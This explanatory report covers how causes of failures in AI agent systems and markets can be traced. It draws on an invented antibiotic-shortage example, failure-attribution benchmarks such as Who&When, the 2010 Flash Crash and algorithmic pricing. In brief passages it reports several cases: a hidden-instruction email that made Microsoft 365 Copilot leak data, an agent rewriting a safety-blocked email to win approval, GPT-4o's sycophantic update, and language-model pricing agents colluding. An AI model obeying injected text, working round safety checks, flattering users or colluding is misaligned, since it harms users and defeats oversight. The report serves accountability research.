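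where P stands for probability. Suppose an investigator simulates the antibiotic market 100 times with the cancellation and the clinic runs out in 90 of them. Without the cancellation, it runs out in 30. The wholesaler's contribution is then 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6. Hu and colleagues call κ a "theoretical anchor" because nobody can observe it directly. An investigator has to estimate it from logs, replays and experiments.

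The formula gives a strange answer when many parties each contribute a little. In the earlier example of twenty wholesalers who each ordered a tenth more than usual, removing any one of them still leaves a shortage, so every wholesaler's κ is 0. Hu and colleagues assign any leftover responsibility to institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap but didn't. Tibebu and Shemtaga's axioms rule this out because they require the members' shares to add up to 1.

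Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe in more detail what investigators should have. They borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes that may run from an organisation's habits to one person's slip. For AI agents, they distinguish causes in the system, its context and its "cognition", by which they mean visible mistakes in noticing, interpreting, deciding or acting. They don't imply that an agent thinks like a person. In the clinic's case, the developer might have trained the agent to optimise only for price (system), the agent might have received an outdated price list (context), or it might have mistaken the price of a box for the price of a packet (cognition).

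They identify three types of information that would help to tell these causes apart:

| Information | What it might include for the purchasing agent | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, price data, written reasoning, orders and cancellations, with times and identifiers | Causes of all three kinds |
| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, recent changes, and a way to run the agent again | Mainly causes in the system; access and settings also allow reruns |
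| Tool information | What the ordering software let the agent do, and any errors it returned | Causes in the context |

Some of this should be left out of a public report because the logs may contain personal data or trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include the less sensitive parts and that firms keep the rest for investigators who request it.

How long firms keep the log matters a great deal. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 the AI company Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. The clinic ran out of antibiotics 21 days after the cancellation, so under a 30-day rule an investigator would have nine days to request the log. A regulator who arrived two months later would find no log unless the wholesaler had kept its own copy. Some customers have agreements under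 which the AI company stores no data. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for longer when agents handle riskier tasks, such as financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

### Measuring whether a chain is traceable

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose ways to measure how good a set of records is. Two of them concern the chain of responsibility behind an action, which runs from whatever carried it out back to the person or organisation that started it:

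- *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the investigator can recover the whole chain.
- *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of members that she can recover, counting back from the one that acted and stopping at the first gap.

Suppose the wholesaler's agents cancelled 20 orders. Behind each cancellation was the same chain of four members: a negotiating agent, the agent that compared suppliers, the purchasing agent and the manager who set it up. For 14 of the cancellations, the log identifies all four. Completeness is therefore 14/20, or 0.7. For the other six, it identifies only the negotiating agent, so depth is

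(14 × 4 + 6 × 1) / 20 = 62 / 20 = 3.1

If the log also identified the next two members in those six cases, depth would rise to 74/20, or 3.7, but completeness would still be 0.7. Depth can mislead an investigator who doesn't know how long the chains are. If every chain had ten members and she recovered five of each, depth would be 5, which sounds better than 3.1, but completeness would be 0.

Someone must already know the true chains to calculate either number, so the measures are more useful for testing a logging system in advance than for investigating a shortage. They also cover only where an action came from. A wholesaler with perfect completeness knows who was behind every cancellation but may not know that one of them left a clinic out of stock. Nian and colleagues say that when several components jointly produce an outcome, investigators need to recover the network of influences among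 them, which takes much more work.

A long log can still omit what an investigator needs. Suppose the wholesaler has a rule that a manager must approve any cancellation of more than 500 packets. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke the rule, however many entries it has. Nian and colleagues also describe a case in which a safety check blocks an agent's email, and the agent then rewrites it and gets a person's approval. A log that shows only the email it finally sent would leave out the most important part, which is how the email came to be approved.

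Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. One method is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the link to the later ones. A digital signature then lets outsiders check the record without relying on the firm. The firm has to do this from the start, because a signature can't show whether someone edited the log before it was signed.

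Keeping such records doesn't seem to slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues tested a program that intercepts each of an agent's actions, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model usually takes one to thirty seconds to respond. The program was more reliable at recording which agent acted than at recording the chain of agents behind it. Members of the team had built the tools themselves, and they did not fully audit a working system.

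Agent identifiers would help fill in the missing part of the chain. If the wholesaler gave each helper agent its own identity instead of a shared login, the manufacturer's log could show which one cancelled the order. Nian and colleagues describe a related proposal for signed tokens that record who has authorised an agent to do what. Such a token can show that the manager allowed the negotiating agent to cancel orders, but not why it cancelled this one or what happened afterwards.

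### Why firms might not keep records

Competition may reward firms that don't keep better records. Hu and colleagues argue that testing how agents work together benefits everyone in a market, while the firm that does it bears the cost. Suppose a test costs a wholesaler £100,000 and prevents shortages that would have cost ten wholesalers £30,000 each. The test saves the industry £300,000, but the wholesaler that pays for it loses £70,000, so each would prefer to let another one pay.

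A firm may worry less about the cost of recording an action than about a full log exposing its prices to competitors or its mistakes to a court. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about legal liability can discourage firms from documenting incidents thoroughly.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that competition has long led firms to cut corners on safety, and that the solutions are well known. In meatpacking, mining and steamboats, they note, firms neglected safety because other people suffered the harm. Regulators can require inspections or make firms pay for the harm they cause. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that the more careful makers of self-driving cars have done better. Waymo leads on safety, while Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind.

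They admit that this hasn't worked for social media. When a self-driving car hits someone, it is fairly easy to blame the car, and the company's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to establish whether a platform's recommendation system has harmed its users, and researchers still disagree. This seriously weakens the idea that institutions will solve the problem, because liability and reputation work best when people can trace the harm. A shortage that passes through six firms may be as hard to trace as the harms of social media. Regulators could avoid this difficulty by requiring firms to keep records before any harm occurs, because they could then fine a firm for having no log without proving who caused a shortage.

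In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the same institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't both support requirements for transparency and auditing. At the time, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government. They also concede that slow adoption of AI by organisations doesn't hold back a malicious user. Such a user wouldn't keep honest logs either.

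Even if every firm keeps good records, each may hold only part of the chain. Nian and colleagues point out that people and programs often copy an agent's output into an email or a report, and the record of where it came from is lost. They tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing, so an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, it attributed roughly 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its score for naming the right agent was only 21.5% to 24.5%, although rival methods scored 4.2% at most. The method may help when logs are missing, but it does not replace them.

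A regulator with the power to demand every firm's logs could combine them. According to Nian and colleagues, no one has yet solved the problem of how firms could do this among themselves without anyone seeing the complete record.

### Knowing what happened but not why

A log can show that the purchasing agent received a new price at 9.14 and cancelled the order at 9.15, but not that it cancelled because of the price. The agent may have written down its reasoning, but Ezell and colleagues warn that such text doesn't always accurately describe the process that produced the decision.

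Outside researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. They could not tell whether the assistant had failed to distinguish those instructions from its user's, or had identified them as suspicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw without publishing enough to settle the question. Knowing that an attack works is often enough to stop a particular harm, but people need to know why it works to judge whether a slightly different email would also succeed.

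Sometimes even the developer doesn't know why a model behaves as it does. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had access to its own model, training data and records of changes, yet Ezell and colleagues report that the cause was not obvious to it. OpenAI's best guess was that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause the problem. This is better evidence of real opacity than a missing log, because more record-keeping might not have helped. It also fits Grace and colleagues' point about training, since the company could not foresee how its changes would interact. But it doesn't show that a less capable model would have been easier to explain.

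### Checking an answer without understanding it

People can sometimes verify a result without understanding how anyone found it. Mathematics offers an impressive example.

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an unreleased model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, presents solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. According to a statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments and people used the same model to write them up. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a language that reduces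 the need for expert review by letting a computer check every step of a proof.

Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript was 249 pages long and that the Lean files contained no uses of "sorry", the word an author can write in Lean in place of a missing step.

If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions in the file. A reader has to trust the checking program, but doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof or follow its argument. The checking program is the same for every proof, and people can take their time inspecting it.

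She also has to check that the file proves the intended theorem. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction may look just like the one in the textbook but mean something different. An author can also add an assumption as an axiom, which Lean will accept without proof. More generally, Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* says that experts still have to judge whether the code matches the informal argument and whether the result matters. When a result has no Lean proof, they have to check the reasoning itself.

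A checked proof may also not help mathematicians understand why the theorem is true. It might consist of thousands of small steps and contain no idea that they can use elsewhere. The proof doesn't show how the model came up with the argument, either.

Still, greater capability made the output easier to trust in this case. A weaker model might have found a promising argument but been unable to translate it into Lean, leaving experts to check it by hand. Vinge's principle still holds, since nobody could have predicted the proofs without being able to find them, but people can check a proof without having predicted it.

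Doing the same for the antibiotic market would be harder. The purchasing agent could produce a delivery plan and a proof that no clinic will run out as long as weekly demand stays below 40 packets and every lorry arrives within three days. A program could check the proof, much as engineers already use formal verification on AI-written code. But the proof would not cover what happens if the rival wholesalers start hoarding, unless someone had included them. Nobody knows how to state "this order will cause no trouble elsewhere" as exactly as mathematicians state what they want to prove, so a computer cannot check it.

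### Asking AI for an explanation

OpenAI also released the model's narration of its own thinking for each of the ten August results. These narrations might give mathematicians the insight that a Lean file doesn't provide. But Lean checks only the proof, so even if the theorem is correct, the model's account of how it found the proof could be wrong.

A common objection to AI-written explanations is that people who can't understand one system must then trust a second system, or the first system's account of itself. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful. They suggest that simpler, more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones, and they argue that advances in AI make deception easier to detect as well as to carry out. But a simpler overseer may not be able to follow a more capable system's plan, and an equally capable overseer may be just as hard for people to check.

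Moving trust can still be worthwhile if it moves to something people can check more easily. A Lean proof moves it from a huge model to a checking program that people can examine, while a narration leaves it almost where it was. Most explanations of an agent's behaviour would fall somewhere in between, depending on whether people can test them. Suppose an AI investigator tells the regulator that the purchasing agent cancelled the antibiotic because its price had risen by a tenth. She can rerun the agent with the old price, and if it still cancels, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. She has nothing to test if the investigator says only that the agent was "optimising its overall purchasing strategy".

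## How well failures can be traced in recorded groups of AI agents

An AI investigator can help the regulator only if it can find the cause of a shortage in the records. Researchers have measured how often AI models can do this on a smaller problem, in which a group of agents has failed at a task and its log has been kept. The models must name the agent and the step that made the group fail, which researchers call failure attribution. Because the log already exists, these tests measure the difficulty of finding a cause in a record separately from the difficulty of obtaining the record.

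Suppose the drug wholesaler asks a group of agents how many packets of the antibiotic a clinic will need for the next 14 days. The right answer is 70, but the group answers 490.

| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asked the reader to look up the clinic's use and the calculator to work out 14 days' supply |
| 2 | Reader | Opened the clinic's report, which gives 35 packets a week, and wrote down 35 packets a day |
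| 3 | Calculator | Multiplied 35 by 14 and got 490 |
| 4 | Checker | Repeated the multiplication and approved the result |
| 5 | Planner | Answered that the clinic needs 490 packets |

The error becomes visible when the group gives a wrong answer at step 5, but it began at step 2. The calculator did correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and the checker repeated the arithmetic without opening the report.

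Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would have turned the failure into a success. Step 2 passes this test. So does step 4, because a checker that had opened the report could have rescued the answer. When several mistakes pass, the decisive step is the earliest:

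t* = the smallest t for which F(run) = 1 and F(run with step t corrected) = 0

where F is 1 if the group fails and 0 if it succeeds. In the invented log, t* is 2.

*Agent accuracy* is the share of logs in which an investigator names the right agent, and *step accuracy* is the share in which it names the exact step. Some studies also accept steps close to the right one. An investigator that blamed the calculator at step 3 would be wrong on both measures, but its step would count as correct if the scoring allowed an error of one step.

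### The first measurements

Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failure logs from 127 systems and published them as a dataset called Who&When. The agents were trying to use tools such as a web browser to answer questions that take some research. Of the logs, 126 came from teams that a program had assembled, each for a single question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

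Three experts each labelled a third of the logs. They read the logs without rerunning the agents, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They settled these by discussion, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes a log. When an agent had failed to find something online, for example, the experts had to visit the same pages to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

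The researchers then gave the logs to OpenAI's GPT-4o in several ways. Showing it the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent at fault, and it was right 53.5% of the time. Showing it one step at a time until it flagged a mistake worked best for finding the faulty step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. All three figures are averages across the two kinds of log, and across tests with and without the right answer to the agents' question.

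Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because a log has far fewer agents than steps. The methods also did better at finding patterns across logs than at explaining single failures. Across the Magentic-One logs, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. An engineer deciding which agent to improve could use that result even though many of the individual answers were wrong.

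### What the best methods achieve in late 2026

The best methods now find about half of the decisive steps in Who&When's short logs and about a third in its long ones. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reached 50.0% and 32.8% without giving the investigator the right answers. Their program works like this:

1. It finds the step where the failure became visible.
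2. It traces backwards through the steps whose information fed into that one.
3. It goes forwards again, noting where a mistake entered, spread or was corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents kept repeating something that didn't work.
4. From this it picks up to four suspects, and a model judges which of them, if corrected, would have saved the run.

The model doing all this was GPT-4o, so the improvement over 2025 came from the method and not from a newer model.

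*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten existing methods alongside a new one, this time supplying the right answers. The best score on short logs was 54.8%, from the new method running on GLM-5.3-Flash. The best on long logs was 36.2%, from an existing method running on Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the 2025 study, the best scores with the right answers supplied were 25.5% on short logs and 7.0% on long ones.

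Some of this progress may come from fitting methods to the Who&When dataset, which is small and has been public since 2025. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to turn each step into a list of numbers, then trains a small network to score the steps. It reports beating the strongest rival method tested by 4.8 percentage points on short logs and 10.4 on long ones. The scoring uses each step's position in the log, which helps if decisive errors in Who&When tend to occur in particular places, but might help less with a different group of agents.

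*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, has much longer logs, with an average of 156 steps. It contains 1,140 failures from tasks such as coding, planning trips and using websites. In the median log, another 48 steps follow the decisive one. At step 73 of one log, a group of travel-planning agents recorded a hotel's nightly price as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected an unrelated mistake in the food budget but not the hotel total.

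On these logs, the best of five existing methods, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step 13.2% of the time. With the same model, a new method that compares each suspicious step with the instructions the agent had received found it 24.1% of the time. Luo and colleagues' best result on the same dataset was similar, at 23.6%. The new method named the right agent 51.1% of the time. Always blaming the role most often at fault in that type of task would have been right 40.3% of the time, so the improvement was only 10.8 percentage points.

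### Long logs and early mistakes

Accuracy seems to fall as logs grow longer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues grouped the Magentic-One logs by length and found that all their methods did worse on longer logs, almost never finding the exact step in logs of 93 to 130 steps. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, since a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right in a ten-step log and a one in a hundred chance in a hundred-step log. A better method may reduce the drop. The step accuracy of Liao and colleagues' method held up fairly well across six length groups, although each group contained only 9 to 11 logs.

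Methods also score lower on LongRCA Bench than on Who&When, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to length, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how the agents are organised.

The length of a run may matter less than the distance between a mistake and its visible effects. In Magentic-One's runs, the investigator in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. An early mistake in planning may show up only when later steps go wrong, while a late mistake tends to leave an obvious contradiction nearby. In the other two systems studied, however, accuracy hardly depended on when the error occurred.

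If the Magentic-One pattern carries over to markets, the antibiotic shortage would be hard to trace, because the order was cancelled three weeks before the shelf was empty.

### Fuller records and shorter reading

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they were shown. In the invented log, an investigator who sees the reader's figure of 35 packets a day but not the clinic's report can't tell whether the reader misread the report or the report was wrong. Chen and colleagues estimate that such gaps make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's logs.

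To measure the effect, they collected 220 failures with much fuller records, including each agent's inputs and settings and the design of the system. They then hid some of this from the investigator:

| What the investigator had | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| The full record and the ability to rerun the agents | 67% | 33% |

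The fuller record helped far more than the reruns did. This is good evidence that much opacity depends on what people choose to record, at least inside one system. Having the right answer to the agents' question also helped. Without it, step accuracy on the full record fell from 30% to 26%.

However, a model may do worse if it has to read everything. On LongRCA Bench, Luo and colleagues gave GLM-5.3-Flash either the full text of every step or a selection made by their program, which follows handovers between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. In the invented log, the program would follow 490 from the final answer back to the calculator, and 35 from there to the reader. Step accuracy was 19.3% with the full text and 23.6% with the selection, which also included a brief overview of the whole run. In logs with several agents, the selection was about 40% as long as the original.

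These findings are compatible because the program can select the clinic's report only if somebody saved it. A firm would do best to record everything and use a program to choose what the investigator reads first.

### Whether a failure has one cause

People who label the same log independently often blame different steps for a failure. The labellers of LongRCA Bench were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, and some logs went to more than one of them. Pairs of labellers chose the same agent 66% of the time but the same step only 40% of the time. In 38% of pairs, they chose steps more than 20 apart. Chen and colleagues' labellers agreed more closely, scoring 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

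*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that experts disagree because many failures have several plausible causes. Three experts each went through 289 logs and flagged every step that they thought had helped to cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone flagged, only 16% were flagged by all three experts, and 56% by only one. Experts may expect different strategies, so one blames an agent for not searching the web first while another thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code. The paper also concludes that earlier studies made models look bad at tracing failures by accepting only one cause as correct. *DeFA* (2026) likewise notes that some logs in Who&When Pro, a larger dataset made mostly by planting errors, have more than one acceptable answer.

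The conclusion is too favorable to the models. They were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely their ranking of the steps matched the experts' combined ranking, which allowed for several causes. Even so, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 0.44 on long logs, compared with 0.79 on short ones. Random ranking scored 0.13 on the long logs.

Some disagreements about labels also come from oversights. Two experts reviewed the disputed labels in LongRCA Bench, and the final checks removed only 60 of 1,200 logs, for reasons that included unresolved ambiguity.

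People can also disagree about which step to blame even when they agree about what happened. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the point where failure became inevitable. If one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes and misses one, they blame the agent that missed it. In the invented log, they would choose step 4 if the checker was supposed to compare the figures with the clinic's report, while Zhang, Yin and colleagues would choose step 2. Two investigators could therefore give the same account of the misread report and the inadequate check, but one would score zero because they chose different steps.

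That shared account would be a successful trace for the regulator, whichever step she blamed. Step accuracy therefore underestimates how well an investigator can reconstruct a chain of events, although it is hard to say by how much.

### Whether stronger models trace better

In 2025, stronger models were not clearly better at tracing failures. Reading the Magentic-One logs step by step, GPT-4o found the decisive step 7.9% of the time. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, found it 13.8% of the time, but DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, found it 6.9% of the time.

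Later results show a clearer advantage for leading models over very small ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and five leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On Who&When's short logs, the small models found 8% to 22% of the decisive steps and the leading ones found 43% to 52%. On long logs, the ranges were 0% to 11% and 25% to 39%. Even the weakest commercial model found more than twice as many steps on long logs as the best small one, though Zheng and colleagues call this lead modest. The ranking of the five commercial models on long logs means little, because their percentages imply a test set of only 28 such logs, of which each model solved between 7 and 11.

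The small models may contain more information about failures than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the decisive step from a model's internal activity. For a 7-billion-parameter model in the Qwen family, the classifier found 47.6% of the decisive steps in short logs, while the model itself found 14.3% with the best prompt. But the classifiers, unlike the prompted models, were trained on labelled logs, which may explain part of the gap.

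Among recent models, the way the log is presented can matter more than the choice of model. Luo and colleagues measured step accuracy on all 184 Who&When logs, with the right answers supplied:

| How the model worked | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 17.4% | 9.8% | 28.3% |
| Read the whole log with guidance on how to reason about causes | 37.5% | 40.8% | 43.5% |
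| Read a selected and organised log | 44.6% | 46.7% | 46.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly leads when it has to interpret the raw log, but it loses that lead when a program has organised the log first. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B also read logs step by step and scored within four points of each other on each of four sets. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better in their program than three newer models, though they may have designed the program around how GPT-4o behaves.

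### From a closed log to an open network

Most features of these tests make tracing easier than it would be in the antibiotic market. The groups are small, and each belongs to one owner. In Who&When the agents also take turns, so the log records every action in a single sequence. Agents at different wholesalers act at the same time, and an investigator may have to work out from separate logs who reacted to whom.

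The failures are also unusually clear, because every log in these datasets ends in a known one, such as a wrong answer or code that doesn't pass its tests. In a market, someone first has to notice that something has gone wrong, and a few clinics running short could be ordinary bad luck. There may also be no right answer to compare with what happened.

Nobody had a reason to falsify the logs or withhold part of them, but a firm that fears a lawsuit might do either. Planted errors can also make a test easier than a real investigation if the log shows where they are, so before testing its investigator, *BLADE* (2026) removes the descriptive data that would reveal this.

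Other features of the tests make tracing look harder than it needs to be. A firm that keeps full provenance records would give an investigator more to work with than Who&When does. The tests also usually require an automated reading to identify the exact step, while a regulator could spend weeks on a case, question the firms and rerun their agents. The regulator might also need to know only roughly where to look. On LongRCA Bench, the best method's score rises from 24.1% to 37.4% if an answer within five steps of the right one counts as correct.

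It is less clear which way the age of the agents biases the results. The automatically assembled teams in Who&When ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer agents may take on longer jobs and make subtler mistakes, which would be harder to trace, but they may also make fewer mistakes for an investigator to sift through. On Who&When, the investigators have improved since 2025 while the agents in the logs have stayed the same, so the rising scores don't show whether tracing keeps pace when both become more capable.

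## What investigators found when they traced real events

Investigators have also tried to trace the effects of real systems outside such tests. The systems in the four cases below range in capability from a trading program that followed one rule to OpenAI agents that broke into another company. Comparing the cases gives some idea of whether causes are harder to trace when systems are more capable.

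### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4% for the day when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. No news could explain the sudden price swings. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 within four minutes, and someone paid almost $100,000 for a share in Apple.

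The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated the crash of 6 May 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and their final ones to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Investigators spent much of that time on the trading records. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that the preliminary inquiry alone used data on more than 19 billion shares. Thomases, in the trade-press column *A Step in the Right Direction*, describes dozens of regulators spending four months on the exchanges' separate audit trails, which did not match and were sometimes wrong. The SEC conceded the problem in the Federal Register's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), a rule that required the industry to build a single record of all trading.

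The regulators concluded that the trigger was one large sale. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote their account at length. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company left the selling to a program with a very simple rule:

contracts to sell now = 9% of the contracts that everyone traded in the last minute

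The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Suppose traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute, so the program aims to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders buy those and immediately resell them to each other, volume might double to 100,000, and the program would then aim to sell 9,000. But nobody new wants to hold the contracts, so the program sells fastest when buyers are hardest to find. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), an earlier sale of the same size by the same company took more than five hours, while this one took about 20 minutes.

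High-frequency traders, longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs (who profit from price differences between markets) absorbed the first sales. But by 2:45:28 p.m., buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover.

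The selling program could not plan, learn or take price into account. Its rule was simple enough for anyone to understand in a minute, but the crash was still hard to explain because so many other traders were reacting to its sales and to one another. More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini in the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied. The markets were also tightly coupled, so trouble in futures spread to individual shares before people could step in.

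High-frequency traders were the first suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade, and picked out the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. During the crash, these accounts adjusted their holdings to price changes as they had on the previous three days. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the five-second pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while prices were falling steeply. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

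This agrees with the regulators' account but doesn't independently support it, because the regulators based part of that account on an early version of the same research. The records also covered only completed trades, which turned out to matter five years later.

In April 2015 the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market and contributing to the conditions behind the crash (CFTC, 2015). Sarao had been "spoofing", or placing large orders he intended to cancel, to make other traders think there were more sellers than there were. Spoofing hardly shows up in records of completed trades. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a court order in which he admitted the charges. On the day of the crash, his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and they made up 20 to 29% of all sell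 orders in the market. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, just before the steepest fall.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubt that Sarao caused the crash. They examined every order at intervals of a thousandth of a second, including those that never led to a trade. Sarao's program kept its orders several price steps away from the best price on offer. They found that a surplus of orders that far away had almost no relationship with later price changes. They think the large sale, made when traders were already nervous, is enough to explain the crash, and they built a simulation in which such a sale produces one.

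These positions are closer than they look. The court order finds that Sarao contributed to an imbalance between sell and buy orders, which contributed to a shortage of buyers, which, along with other events, contributed to the crash. It does not find that the crash would have been avoided without him. Aldrich and colleagues mainly argue that the crash would probably have happened without him. They also argue that nobody, including Sarao, could have foreseen a crash resulting from his orders.

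Neither side can settle the matter with an experiment. Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat the day, and that researchers have no access to the trading programs that were running. They accept that they can't rule out a large effect from Sarao's distant orders, because some of those programs may have been scanning for such orders and left the market because of them.

Late price reports are another possible cause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of trades in a popular share fund began to arrive late at about the moment the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The stale prices may have frightened traders away, or the rush of trading may have slowed the reports. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, instead stress a breakdown in trading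 between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy futures when they become cheaper than the matching shares, and if they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in a single market. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

Better records resolved some disagreements. Nanex, a data company, had argued that the mutual fund company never placed orders designed to trade immediately at the going price. Menkveld and Yueshen obtained data on the company's own orders and found that about half were of this kind. The regulators had worked out the main sequence of events in under five months. Later researchers corrected some of the facts but still disagreed years later about how much each cause had mattered.

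### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Simple programs can also keep prices high without anyone telling them to collude. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which programs sold competing products. Each program kept a table that listed, for every combination of prices in the previous round, each price it could charge next and an estimate of the profit that price would eventually bring. After each round, it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged. This method, called Q-learning, dates from the 1980s.

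To measure how far the programs had moved from competition towards a cartel, the researchers calculated

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If a firm would earn 100 under competition and 200 in a cartel, and actually earns 180, then Δ is 80/100, or 0.8. The programs typically reached values between 0.7 and 0.9.

The researchers could also find out why prices stayed high. When they forced one program to cut its price for a single round, its rival cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the old level. The programs had learned to respond to a price cut in a way that made it unprofitable. Nobody had programmed this response, but the researchers could trace it because they owned both programs and could change one price while keeping everything else the same. It is less clear how well the result applies to real markets, since the programs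 needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues that Reid and colleagues cite, covers a real market, but the researchers had much less access. They didn't know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as adjusting prices more often or reacting faster to rivals. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted the software. In an earlier version of the study, the rise took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs were slowly learning not to undercut one another. But the researchers couldn't look inside the software or force a station to cut its price, so they have good evidence that margins rose but only indirect evidence of how the software raised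 them.

Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2025), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models such as GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. They instructed the models to seek long-term profit and did not mention collusion. Within a few hundred rounds, prices were well above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes in the instructions had a large effect, and the models charged less when the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually means more sales.

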